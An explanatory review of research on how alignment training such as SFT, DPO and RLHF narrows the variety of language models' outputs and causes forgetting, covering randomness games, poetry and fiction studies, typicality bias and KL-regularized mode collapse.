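Some tasks require a model to be unpredictable. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base model of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four assistants built from it. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three were versions of Tülu 3, taken after SFT, after DPO, and after the full recipe, which ends with reinforcement learning.

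Researchers asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. No model spread its answers evenly, but the aligned models did roughly ten or more times worse than the base models on a standard measure of unevenness. Llama-Instruct answered "7" most of the time. People also favour 7 when asked for a random number, and it was the base model's most common answer too, though by a much smaller margin. Training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing bias. Among the aligned models, the SFT version showed this bias least.

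Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. For the smaller models, West and Potts raised it until each aligned model's next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The aligned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base models', because much of the extra probability went to text that was not a valid answer.

When the models wrote ten numbers at a time, the results looked better. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu versions spread their numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats, which is another human habit. In ten fair draws from eleven numbers, about three repeat an earlier one on average, and only one sequence in 650 has no repeats. The most common number of repeats was zero for every aligned model and three for the base models, the same as for a truly random process.

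Language models aren't needed to generate random numbers, so West and Potts also tested games in which a predictable player loses. In rock paper scissors, the opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always played the move that beats the model's most likely move. If that move has a probability of 50%, the program wins half of the rounds. In hide and seek, the model picked a hiding place each round and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the larger models.

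| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model also did best in both games at 8 billion parameters. In hide and seek, SFT lowered the larger model's score by 45 points, and DPO lowered it by another 36. Aligned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, much as people do.

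A real opponent could not see a model's probabilities, so the scores exaggerate how badly the aligned models would do in an ordinary game. An assistant with access to a programming tool could also use it to choose moves at random. West and Potts add that poor play might be good for safety, since unpredictable strategies are mostly useful in competitive and sometimes deceptive settings.

### Pleasant poems and original ones

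West and Potts asked the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems on everyday topics. For each of four topics (coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones), they took five random poems each from the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model. People then compared pairs of poems on the same topic. Some judged which was more original, some which was more pleasant and some which they preferred. West and Potts collected 60 comparisons for each topic and question, then used a statistical model like the one behind reward models to rank the 15 poems and pick a winner.

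| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic. If all the poems had been equally likely to win, the chance of this would have been 1 in 81. Its winning poem about coffee began "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", whereas all five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep began with "Softly".

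People's preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training a reward model on such preferences would tend to raise its scores for pleasant poems somewhat, but would do almost nothing to raise its scores for original ones. The base model's poems had the lowest median preference rank, 10.5 out of 15, yet one of them was the favourite on its topic.

The test is small, with only 60 poems from three models. West and Potts picked winners, which measures a model's best work instead of its typical work, because people judge art by its best examples. The people in the study mostly liked the aligned poems more, so the result supports a narrower claim than "aligned models write worse poetry".

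### Which stage narrows the answers?

Early work attributed the loss of variety to preference training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with RLHF on summarising and following instructions. RLHF handled inputs unlike the training data better, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less familiar. But its answers were significantly less varied than SFT's on several measures. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) points out that this loss of variety appeared in the summaries, while the difference on instruction following was not meaningful.

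A comparison that starts from SFT misses any variety SFT removed. Karouzos and colleagues measured that too, testing 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. The table shows the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
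|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of the Think model's loss of variety happened at SFT. After that stage, it had 36% of the base model's variety on GSM8K. The Instruct model also lost more variety at SFT than at DPO, according to the averages reported by Karouzos and colleagues, although they describe the loss as happening at DPO. DPO removed more than SFT on six of the 15 tasks, including news summaries and algebra. On story writing, SFT removed 49% and DPO 9%.

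The Instruct figures also do not show that variety rose during the model's SFT stage. That stage began from the Think model, whose own SFT had reduced variety by 62%, and the further training on demonstrations increased it again. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since the Think model copied two closely related teachers and the Instruct model's demonstrations came from more sources. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared existing models and did not vary the data themselves.

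The RL-Zero versions, which skip SFT and DPO, kept 71–105% of the base model's variety, depending on the task, with a median of 94%. They were also much weaker, solving 50–61% of GSM8K problems on one attempt, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A language model judged their stories to be no better than the base model's, but it preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time.

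To check whether long reasoning narrows the answers, Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models reply without it. They report that variety did not recover on any task, which fits most of their results but not those for summaries of Reddit posts. Without reasoning, the finished model's variety on these summaries rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the judge preferred its summary to a human-written one only 13% of the time, down from 38%, so much of the new variety may have come from bad summaries.

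### Counting only good answers

Bad answers inflate variety scores. A model that makes eight different mistakes in a maths problem scores high for variety, and training that removes the mistakes lowers the score even if the model still uses every correct method. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice on six tasks with answers that a program can check, once across all 16 answers and once across only the correct ones.

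On GSM8K, variety across all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model, and variety across correct answers fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The fall of 0.085 among correct answers is a real narrowing, while the rest of the 0.121 fall across all answers comes from the model making fewer errors. Karouzos and colleagues attribute to real narrowing 83% of the loss for following explicit instructions, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for the MBPP programming problems and less than 10% for the HumanEval programming problems.

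Those shares are approximate. The averages in the same paper imply about 70% for the Think model on GSM8K and 65% on MBPP. The method also needs at least two correct answers per problem, so the base model's score for correct answers covers fewer problems than the Think model's, and probably easier ones. These limitations are unlikely to explain the large difference between tasks. Training removed mostly errors from the HumanEval programs and mostly acceptable alternatives from the answers to explicit instructions.

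A small example shows how a base model can win on variety and lose on the number of distinct good answers. Suppose people want ideas for a story. The base model writes a good idea 20% of the time, drawn evenly from 50 good ones, and every bad idea is different. The aligned model writes a good idea 90% of the time but knows only five. If a model writes a good idea with probability $g$, drawn evenly from $m$, then after $n$ attempts the expected number of different good ideas is

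$$m\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{g}{m}\right)^{n}\right).$$

| Ideas requested | Base: different ideas | Base: different good ideas | Aligned: different ideas | Aligned: different good ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 96.5 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 5.0 |

The base model's ideas are always more varied, but someone who asks for ten gets twice as many different good ones from the aligned model. The base model overtakes it at the 27th attempt, and even then someone has to separate the good ideas from the bad. So the aligned model suits a person who wants one or a few answers, and the base model could suit a search that generates thousands and can check them with little effort.

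The HumanEval results resemble the top row of the table. The base model's programs had a variety score of 0.411, against 0.093 for the finished Instruct model. Among programs that worked, however, the structure of the code varied almost equally, with scores of 0.590 for the base model and 0.593 for the Instruct model. The Instruct model solved 98% of the problems within 16 attempts and the base model only 14%. The paper elsewhere gives the base model an accuracy of 18% per attempt, which is impossible if it solved only 14% of the problems in 16 attempts. The 14% is therefore doubtful, but the base model is far behind on either figure.

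The lost variety can be useful in mathematics. Taking the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, because its wrong answers differed from one another while its correct answers agreed. The same vote added only 0.4 points for the Think model, whose answers were nearly all alike. The Think model was still much more accurate, at 93%, so it hardly needed the vote.

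*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) cites a study by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models could outperform both base and SFT models when variety was weighted by quality. This is consistent with the poetry contest, because a base model can write the most original poem even if an aligned model writes more poems worth reading.

### Flatter stories

Researchers can compare a model's fiction with a human author's, even though no program can mark a story as correct. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue it.

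They measured three things in each continuation. For theme, they computed how far the meaning moves from each sentence to the next, then how uneven those steps are. A story that lingers on a subject and suddenly leaves it scores higher than one that moves at a constant pace. For emotion, a classifier labelled every sentence. For style, they used embeddings designed to ignore content and measured how much the style varied from story to story. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

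| Writer of the continuation | Unevenness of theme | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral | Variation in style (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 0.105 | 20% | 21% | 29% | 1 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 47% | 33% | 13% | 6.0 |
| Finished model | 0.081 | 7.5% | 13% | 45% | 0.5 |

The finished model moved between subjects more evenly than the human authors and wrote with less conflict and more neutral narration. Its variation in style fell below the human level after SFT, to 0.84, and DPO cut it to about half. The model's five continuations of the same opening also became more alike with training, which is useful evidence because comparing one model with hundreds of authors might make any model look uniform.

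The three kinds of source affected the finished model's continuations less than they affected people's. The share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between the most and least charged sources in the human continuations, and by 3.3 points in the finished model's. Stories from *The New Yorker* changed the most because they were furthest from the style the model uses for everything.

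One could see this as good editing, since the base model's fiction is melodramatic and erratic. Li and colleagues reject that reading. One of their reasons is that the finished model ends up further from human emotion than the base model was, but their figures do not support this. The base model's conflict was about 27 points above the human level and the finished model's about 12 points below it, and the two missed the human level of neutral narration by about the same amount in opposite directions. The finished model did move further from the human authors on style and theme.

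The study had no human readers, so it cannot show whether people notice or mind the flattening. The base model received only the opening of each story, while the other versions received an instruction in a chat format. This difference may account for part of the change at SFT. Effects on a population of writers may matter more than effects on a single story. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved individual stories but made different people's stories more alike.

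### Can users ask for something different?

A narrow default would matter less if users could get something else by asking. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether they can, using questions about everyday decisions on which cultures differ. Each question describes a situation and offers two reasonable actions, such as one that puts personal choice first and one that puts the needs of the group first.

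They covered six such pairs of values. For each pair, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, then tested both copies on new questions, including some about areas of life not covered in training. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, as intended. As training continued, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, which they had followed reliably at the start. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the second worse. The second effect appeared later when the models answered in their own words, and some that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it.

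A model may fail to take the other side because it refuses to, or because it can no longer identify what that side would say. To distinguish these explanations, Dierking and colleagues described a value and asked which of the two actions expressed it. Models failed this test on most of the questions where they would not follow the instruction, so refusal explains only a small part of the loss.

The models still had the knowledge, however. The final Llama models scored near zero on both tests, but brief training to match values with actions raised both scores above 90% on new questions. The models mostly kept their trained defaults. Some of the recovery may come from practice with the format, since the two tests use similar wording. But so little training could hardly have taught the models cultural values from scratch, which suggests that the earlier training had made the ability hard to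 reach but had not erased it.

The experiment trains each model towards one side of a single two-option question, with no other goals. Commercial assistants learn from many mixed signals, and the researchers do not claim that those assistants have lost this much. But the result weakens the argument that a model with a narrow default can still take other views when asked. A novelist who wants a narrator with unfashionable values cares less about a model's usual opinion than about whether it can write convincingly from another one.

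### Is the sameness already in the base model?

West later returned to the subject with Fortier and Chen. They argue that alignment training mostly reveals a sameness already present in the base model. They began with 100 open-ended questions and 50 answers to each from versions of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. After SFT, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most questions, and later training stages raised it only modestly.

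They then fine-tuned the base model of Llama 3.1 on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics tested. The model still clearly favoured one image for four of the five topics. Next they added one metaphor about each topic to the training data. When it used the image the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the model's metaphors. The model did not adopt metaphors that compared the topic to food. After training on a line that called time a sandwich, it still called time a river in 48% of cases.

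Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify sameness but not introduce it. Their follow-up limits that claim, because the model learned the food metaphor from only five to seven copies. Real training sets contain millions of examples, and a pattern shared by many of them could have the same effect as repeated copies.

Their clearest evidence comes from base models, which have had no fine-tuning. When Llama's base model was asked to complete a plain sentence about time, it compared time to things as varied as rubber bands and worms. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", it called time a river in 87% of its answers. With the same prompt, the base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 called time a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers, respectively. A base model can imitate many kinds of writer, and the helpful assistant seems to be an unusually predictable one.

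This changes part of the explanation for the loss, but the loss remains. The base model gives varied metaphors with a plain prompt and predictable ones with an assistant's opening, and training makes the assistant the default. The habits also don't always carry over from the base model, since the most common image for some topics differed between it and the finished model. Li and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than base training text.

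Models can also vary too much. Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with the people it is meant to represent, by asking how often two answers to the same prompt match. For answers with probabilities $p(y)$, the chance of a match is

$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2.$$

If people give answers A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, two randomly chosen answers match 38% of the time. If a model always gives A, its answers match 100% of the time, 2.6 times as often. If a model gives 20 different answers equally often, its answers match only 5% of the time, and it represents those people just as poorly.

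They tested four small instruction-tuned models. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four repeated themselves between 1.6 and 2.9 times as often as the human respondents. On programming problems, they measured how similar the programs were instead of requiring an exact match. The ratios there ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. The base model in the fiction study is a more extreme case, since its style varied six times as much as that of human authors.

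SFT on human answers moved the models towards the human level from both directions. The reason is that the SFT loss measures the forward KL divergence from people's answers $p$ to the model's answers $q$, and the authors prove that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

At a divergence of 0.01, for example, the chance of a match differs from the human one by at most ten percentage points. A model that copies its demonstrators closely must therefore vary about as much as they do. If two similar models wrote the demonstrations, as they did for Olmo 3 Think, a close copy's output will be about as narrow as those demonstrations.

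## Why does alignment training cost ability?

Researchers have traced the losses to two main mechanisms, forgetting and sharpening. In forgetting, training on new answers changes how a model responds to unrelated prompts, which lowers its scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Sharpening makes a model's most common answers even more common, so it mainly reduces the variety of its answers.

### How new training damages old abilities

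A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves its answers about chemistry also slightly changes its translations from French. The SFT loss is computed only on the demonstrations, so it does not penalize such side effects.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves an extreme version of this. It treats a model's output as a mixture of old behaviour, with weight $w$, and new behaviour, with weight $1 - w$. If SFT uses only examples of the new behaviour, and the two kinds of answer do not overlap, the loss is $-\log(1 - w)$ plus a constant. The first term falls from 0.69 at $w = 0.5$ to 0.11 at $w = 0.1$, and is lowest at $w = 0$. Minimising the loss therefore removes the old behaviour completely, even though the model could have kept it.

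This trade-off is not inevitable in real models, because their probabilities sum to one separately for each prompt. Learning to answer chemistry questions therefore doesn't reduce the probability available for translating French sentences. Any damage to translation must come through the shared parameters, and its size depends on how training changes them.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts this damage. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or reinforcement learning, and tested it on six benchmarks of other abilities. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well.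 Reinforcement learning hardly changed the benchmark scores, whereas SFT lowered them substantially, especially after training on mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference.

They then moved to a much smaller problem, where they could train many networks to completion. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothes and to label pictures of digits, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit and any odd one for an odd digit. They fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

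$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A simple curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. The size of the change in the parameters explained at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

Many different models can solve the new task perfectly, and some are much closer to the original than others. Suppose the original network labels a picture of a 4 as "4" 50% of the time, "8" 30% of the time and "9" 20% of the time, and the new task counts both "4" and "8" as correct. Removing "9" and rescaling the other two gives 62.5% for "4" and 37.5% for "8", and the divergence from this new distribution to the original is 0.22. SFT on demonstrations that always use the label "8" would produce an equally accurate network with a divergence of 1.20.

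Shenfeld and colleagues prove that removing the wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest always gives the fully correct distribution closest to the original. Under further assumptions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the closest correct model that the network can represent. The proof uses the divergence from the new model to the original, whereas the divergence in the opposite direction best predicted forgetting. This difference matters little here, because the proof's direction still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the small experiment.

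A further test supports the idea that the size of the shift matters more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels for the digits would move the network least, then used them for SFT. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

### Whose answers does the model learn from?

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the smaller shift. It uses on-policy data, and it lowers the probability of bad answers as well as raising that of good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by training on the chemistry questions with four methods:

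| | Trains on the model's own answers | Trains on other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uses correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Also uses incorrect answers | GRPO | SimPO |

GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. 1–0 Reinforce ignores the incorrect answers, so it is equivalent to SFT on correct answers the model has just written. Here, SimPO, a relative of DPO, compared correct answers with incorrect ones from another model.

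1–0 Reinforce, which uses on-policy data but no negative examples, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which uses negative examples but no on-policy data, caused about as much as SFT. The reduction in forgetting therefore came from on-policy data rather than negative examples. This contradicts Lai and colleagues, who had credited the negative examples, though the test covers only one task and one small model.

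### Why does SFT forget more?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, first released in October 2025, reached the same conclusion with more models and tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), academic knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, along with mathematics and two safety tests. The SFT demonstrations were correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. These are the results for the larger models, in percentage points, where a negative loss is a gain:

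| Model | Trained on | SFT: gain on task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
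| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT did improve instruction following more than GRPO did, but at a higher cost.

Some of these losses may be recoverable. Before training, a judge preferred Llama's replies in ordinary conversation to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. The figure was zero after SFT on Countdown and 42.0% after GRPO. A model that treated every message as a number puzzle would score zero even if it had kept its other abilities. Chen and colleagues cite research that explains forgetting as a model choosing the wrong behaviour for a prompt, and that reversed it with a carefully chosen prompt.

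The results are puzzling because SFT should preserve old behaviour better than reinforcement learning does. SFT minimises forward KL, which penalises omissions more heavily than the reverse KL that reinforcement learning minimises.

Chen and colleagues answer the puzzle with a simulation in which each answer is a point on a number line. The ideal distribution has an old peak around −3 for what the model already knows and a new peak around 3.5 for the new task. They measured how much of each peak the model covered, from 0 to 1, and stopped training once coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9.

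The first model had only one bell-shaped peak, which started on the old peak and so had to leave it to reach the new one. Coverage of the old peak fell by 0.64 with SFT and by 0.70 with reinforcement learning. SFT kept slightly more, as the usual theory predicts, because it stretched the model's peak across both the old and new peaks.

They then gave the model two peaks, one near the old peak and a spare one at 0.5. The SFT samples came from the new task, around 3.5, where the model assigned almost no probability. SFT first stretched the spare peak towards these samples, then took probability from the old peak to cover them, which reduced coverage of the old peak by 0.12. Reinforcement learning, which used the model's own samples, moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one largely intact.

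Chen and colleagues argue that a language model, which already has many kinds of behaviour, is more like the model with two peaks. Forward KL also protects only what is in the data. Demonstrations of a new task contain few examples of a model's other abilities, so covering the demonstrations does little to preserve those abilities. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the spare peak started further from the new task.

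Other features of reinforcement learning mattered less. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, also forgot little, but this is weaker evidence because they sometimes learned little. On Countdown, REINFORCE improved Llama by 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO. Models trained with SFT forgot much less when they wrote new training answers before each pass through the data.

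### Does the size of the shift explain forgetting?

Both groups credit on-policy data, but they disagree about whether KL divergence explains its effect. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on correct answers that the original model had written before training. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof implies that such answers come from the fully correct distribution closest to the original model, so a model that matched it should forget little. But the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after this training on MMLU, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO.

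The model had in fact moved a long way, with a divergence of 39 compared with 4 after GRPO. It may have memorised the few sampled answers for each question instead of matching the distribution they came from. That would explain why it forgot more than the GRPO model. It would not explain why it forgot more than the model trained on the larger model's answers, because that model had moved even further, with a divergence of 48.

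Across two small models and three tasks, GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence had more forgetting in only two of six cases. The overall correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which probably understates the relationship because it pools tasks with very different scales. Divergences ranged from 35 to 1,255 on Countdown but from 0.4 to 48 on MMLU.

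Other results are also mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that forgetting rose moderately with divergence on one data set but often fell as divergence increased on another. Each comparison had only six results. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning diverged more than an SFT model but kept more of its old ability.

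Rojas Nunez and colleagues examined the models' attention heads, which move information between tokens. The original model used 297 heads for science questions. The SFT model still used about 52% of them, and the model trained with reinforcement learning after SFT used about 68%. Reinforcement learning may have restored some of what SFT had disrupted, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning alone would have done to the original model.

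The evidence that on-policy data reduces forgetting is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a large shift on one task disrupts others, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

### Which losses are due to forgetting?

Forgetting is a good explanation for losses after SFT on text a model would be unlikely to write itself. It fits InstructGPT's lower reading scores after SFT and Huang and colleagues' finding that training on one-line refusals damaged reasoning models far more than training on refusals with reasoning. Neither study measured the divergence, so the explanation is untested in both cases.

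The loss of ability during RLHF is harder to explain, because RLHF trains the model on its own answers. InstructGPT got worse at several tests during RLHF, and so did a small model that Lin and colleagues trained on its own highly scored answers.

The type of reward may explain why. The experiments that favoured reinforcement learning gave every correct answer the same reward, so a model could earn the maximum while staying close to where it started. A reward model's scores usually have no maximum, so training can keep raising them by moving the model further from its starting point, and the KL penalty may be too weak to stop it.

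Even with simple rewards, reinforcement learning can make models forget some of what they could do. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual test problems and found that models lost the ability to solve some of them during training. Adding earlier successful answers back into the training data preserved more of this ability.

### Typicality bias

Sharpening can begin with the people who compare answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference for conventional answers typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model gives it, and write the reward as

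$$r(x, y) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + u(x, y),$$

where $u$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that cancels out.) Substituting this into the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \; e^{\,u(x, y)/\beta}.$$

The bias raises the exponent on the reference model's probability from 1 to $1 + \alpha/\beta$. If several answers are equally good, only the reference model's probability distinguishes them. Raising their probabilities to a power greater than one favours the most likely answer, much as lowering the temperature does.

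To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and tested whether people found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

In four other sets of comparisons, evaluators chose the more typical answer 54–62% of the time. One of those sets used GPT-4's judgements, so the bias isn't limited to people. Some of this bias may be reasonable, since conventional wording can be clearer, and clarity is a part of helpfulness that a correctness rating doesn't measure.

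Suppose that answers A and B are equally good and the reference model gives them 60% and 40% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.57$, the formula gives:

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Exponent | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 58 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Without the bias, the split would stay at 60/40 for every $\beta$.

These figures exaggerate the effect for long answers. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, their estimate implies that the exponent at $\beta = 0.1$ is 1.057 rather than 6.7, so A rises only from 60% to 61%.

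The bias can still matter for long answers, because a conventional story and an unusual one often differ much more than A and B do. If the conventional story's average log-probability per token is 0.4 higher, the bias multiplies its odds by about 10 at $\beta = 0.1$. How much of the loss of variety this explains depends on how strong the penalty is and how well the reward model reproduces people's bias.

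### Collapse by design

Even unbiased rewards can narrow a model's answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compare any two answers, A and B, under the same exact solution:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = e^{\,(r(A) - r(B))/\beta} \; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

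They identify two common conditions under which the best possible model gives little variety:

- The KL penalty is weak and the rewards differ. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. The second-best answer disappears even if it is almost as good.
- The rewards are equal, but the reference model strongly favours one answer. The exponential factor is then one, so the answers keep their original ratio at every value of $\beta$. A correct solution that is a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer.

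The second condition preserves a narrow range of answers but does not create one. The solution can also favour a rarer answer. If B earns 0.1 more than A in the 60/40 example, the two are equally likely at $\beta = 0.25$, and at lower values B dominates. With a suitable penalty and rewards, the objective can therefore keep several good answers. "By design" refers to the settings developers often choose, not to every use of a KL penalty.

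In practice, training can narrow answers more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for writing "1" or "2" in the correct format. The exact solution keeps the original ratio between the two numbers, but in all except one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up writing only one of them, usually the "1" it had favoured at the start.

A simple version of reinforcement learning shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has one adjustable score for each answer and gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 20% and wrong answers the other 50%. The average update raises each correct answer's score in proportion to how often the model gives that answer, so A's score rises 1.5 times as fast as B's. This increases A's lead, so later updates favour A even more. A strong KL penalty would eventually restore the original ratio, but a weak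 one may act too slowly.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that maximising the average reward can itself make a model produce only a few of many equally good outcomes. This also qualifies Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, because the correct model closest to the original would have kept writing both numbers, and most of the runs didn't produce it.

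Sharpening can improve accuracy while narrowing the range of a model's answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that reinforcement learning with checkable answers often makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. If a model always uses its most likely method, it does better on problems where that method works, but it no longer solves problems that only its other methods would occasionally have solved.

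Alignment training can make a model's answers less varied without removing the underlying knowledge. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models could state how often different answers should occur but could not produce them at those rates when asked for one answer at a time.

### Does a model's taste narrow too?

Developers often use one language model to judge another's writing. If training also teaches the judge to prefer predictable text, its judgments could reinforce the loss of variety. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, September 2026) reports a test of this that followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through SFT and DPO. At each stage, the models wrote very short stories and judged stories by the other family.

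The researchers measured how predictable the stories were by averaging the surprise (negative log-probability) that the other family's base model gave to each token.

| Stage | OLMo-2: change in surprise from base model | Zephyr: change in surprise from base model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |
| Final model | −7.7% | (same as DPO) |

For Zephyr, this means the typical probability of the next token rose from about 12% to 21%. Almost all of the change occurred during SFT. DPO did not make the stories any more predictable to the outside model, but it did make them more predictable to the family's own final model, so it still changed the style.

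Training changed the models' judgments of stories much less than it changed their writing. When asked which of two stories was better, each trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one rose by less than one percentage point, if at all. The study used only ten story prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

Another weakness of the design is that every pair compared stories from two different training stages, so a preference for unpredictable writing could look like a preference for more highly trained models. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality from a single model, but too many of the stories did not make sense.

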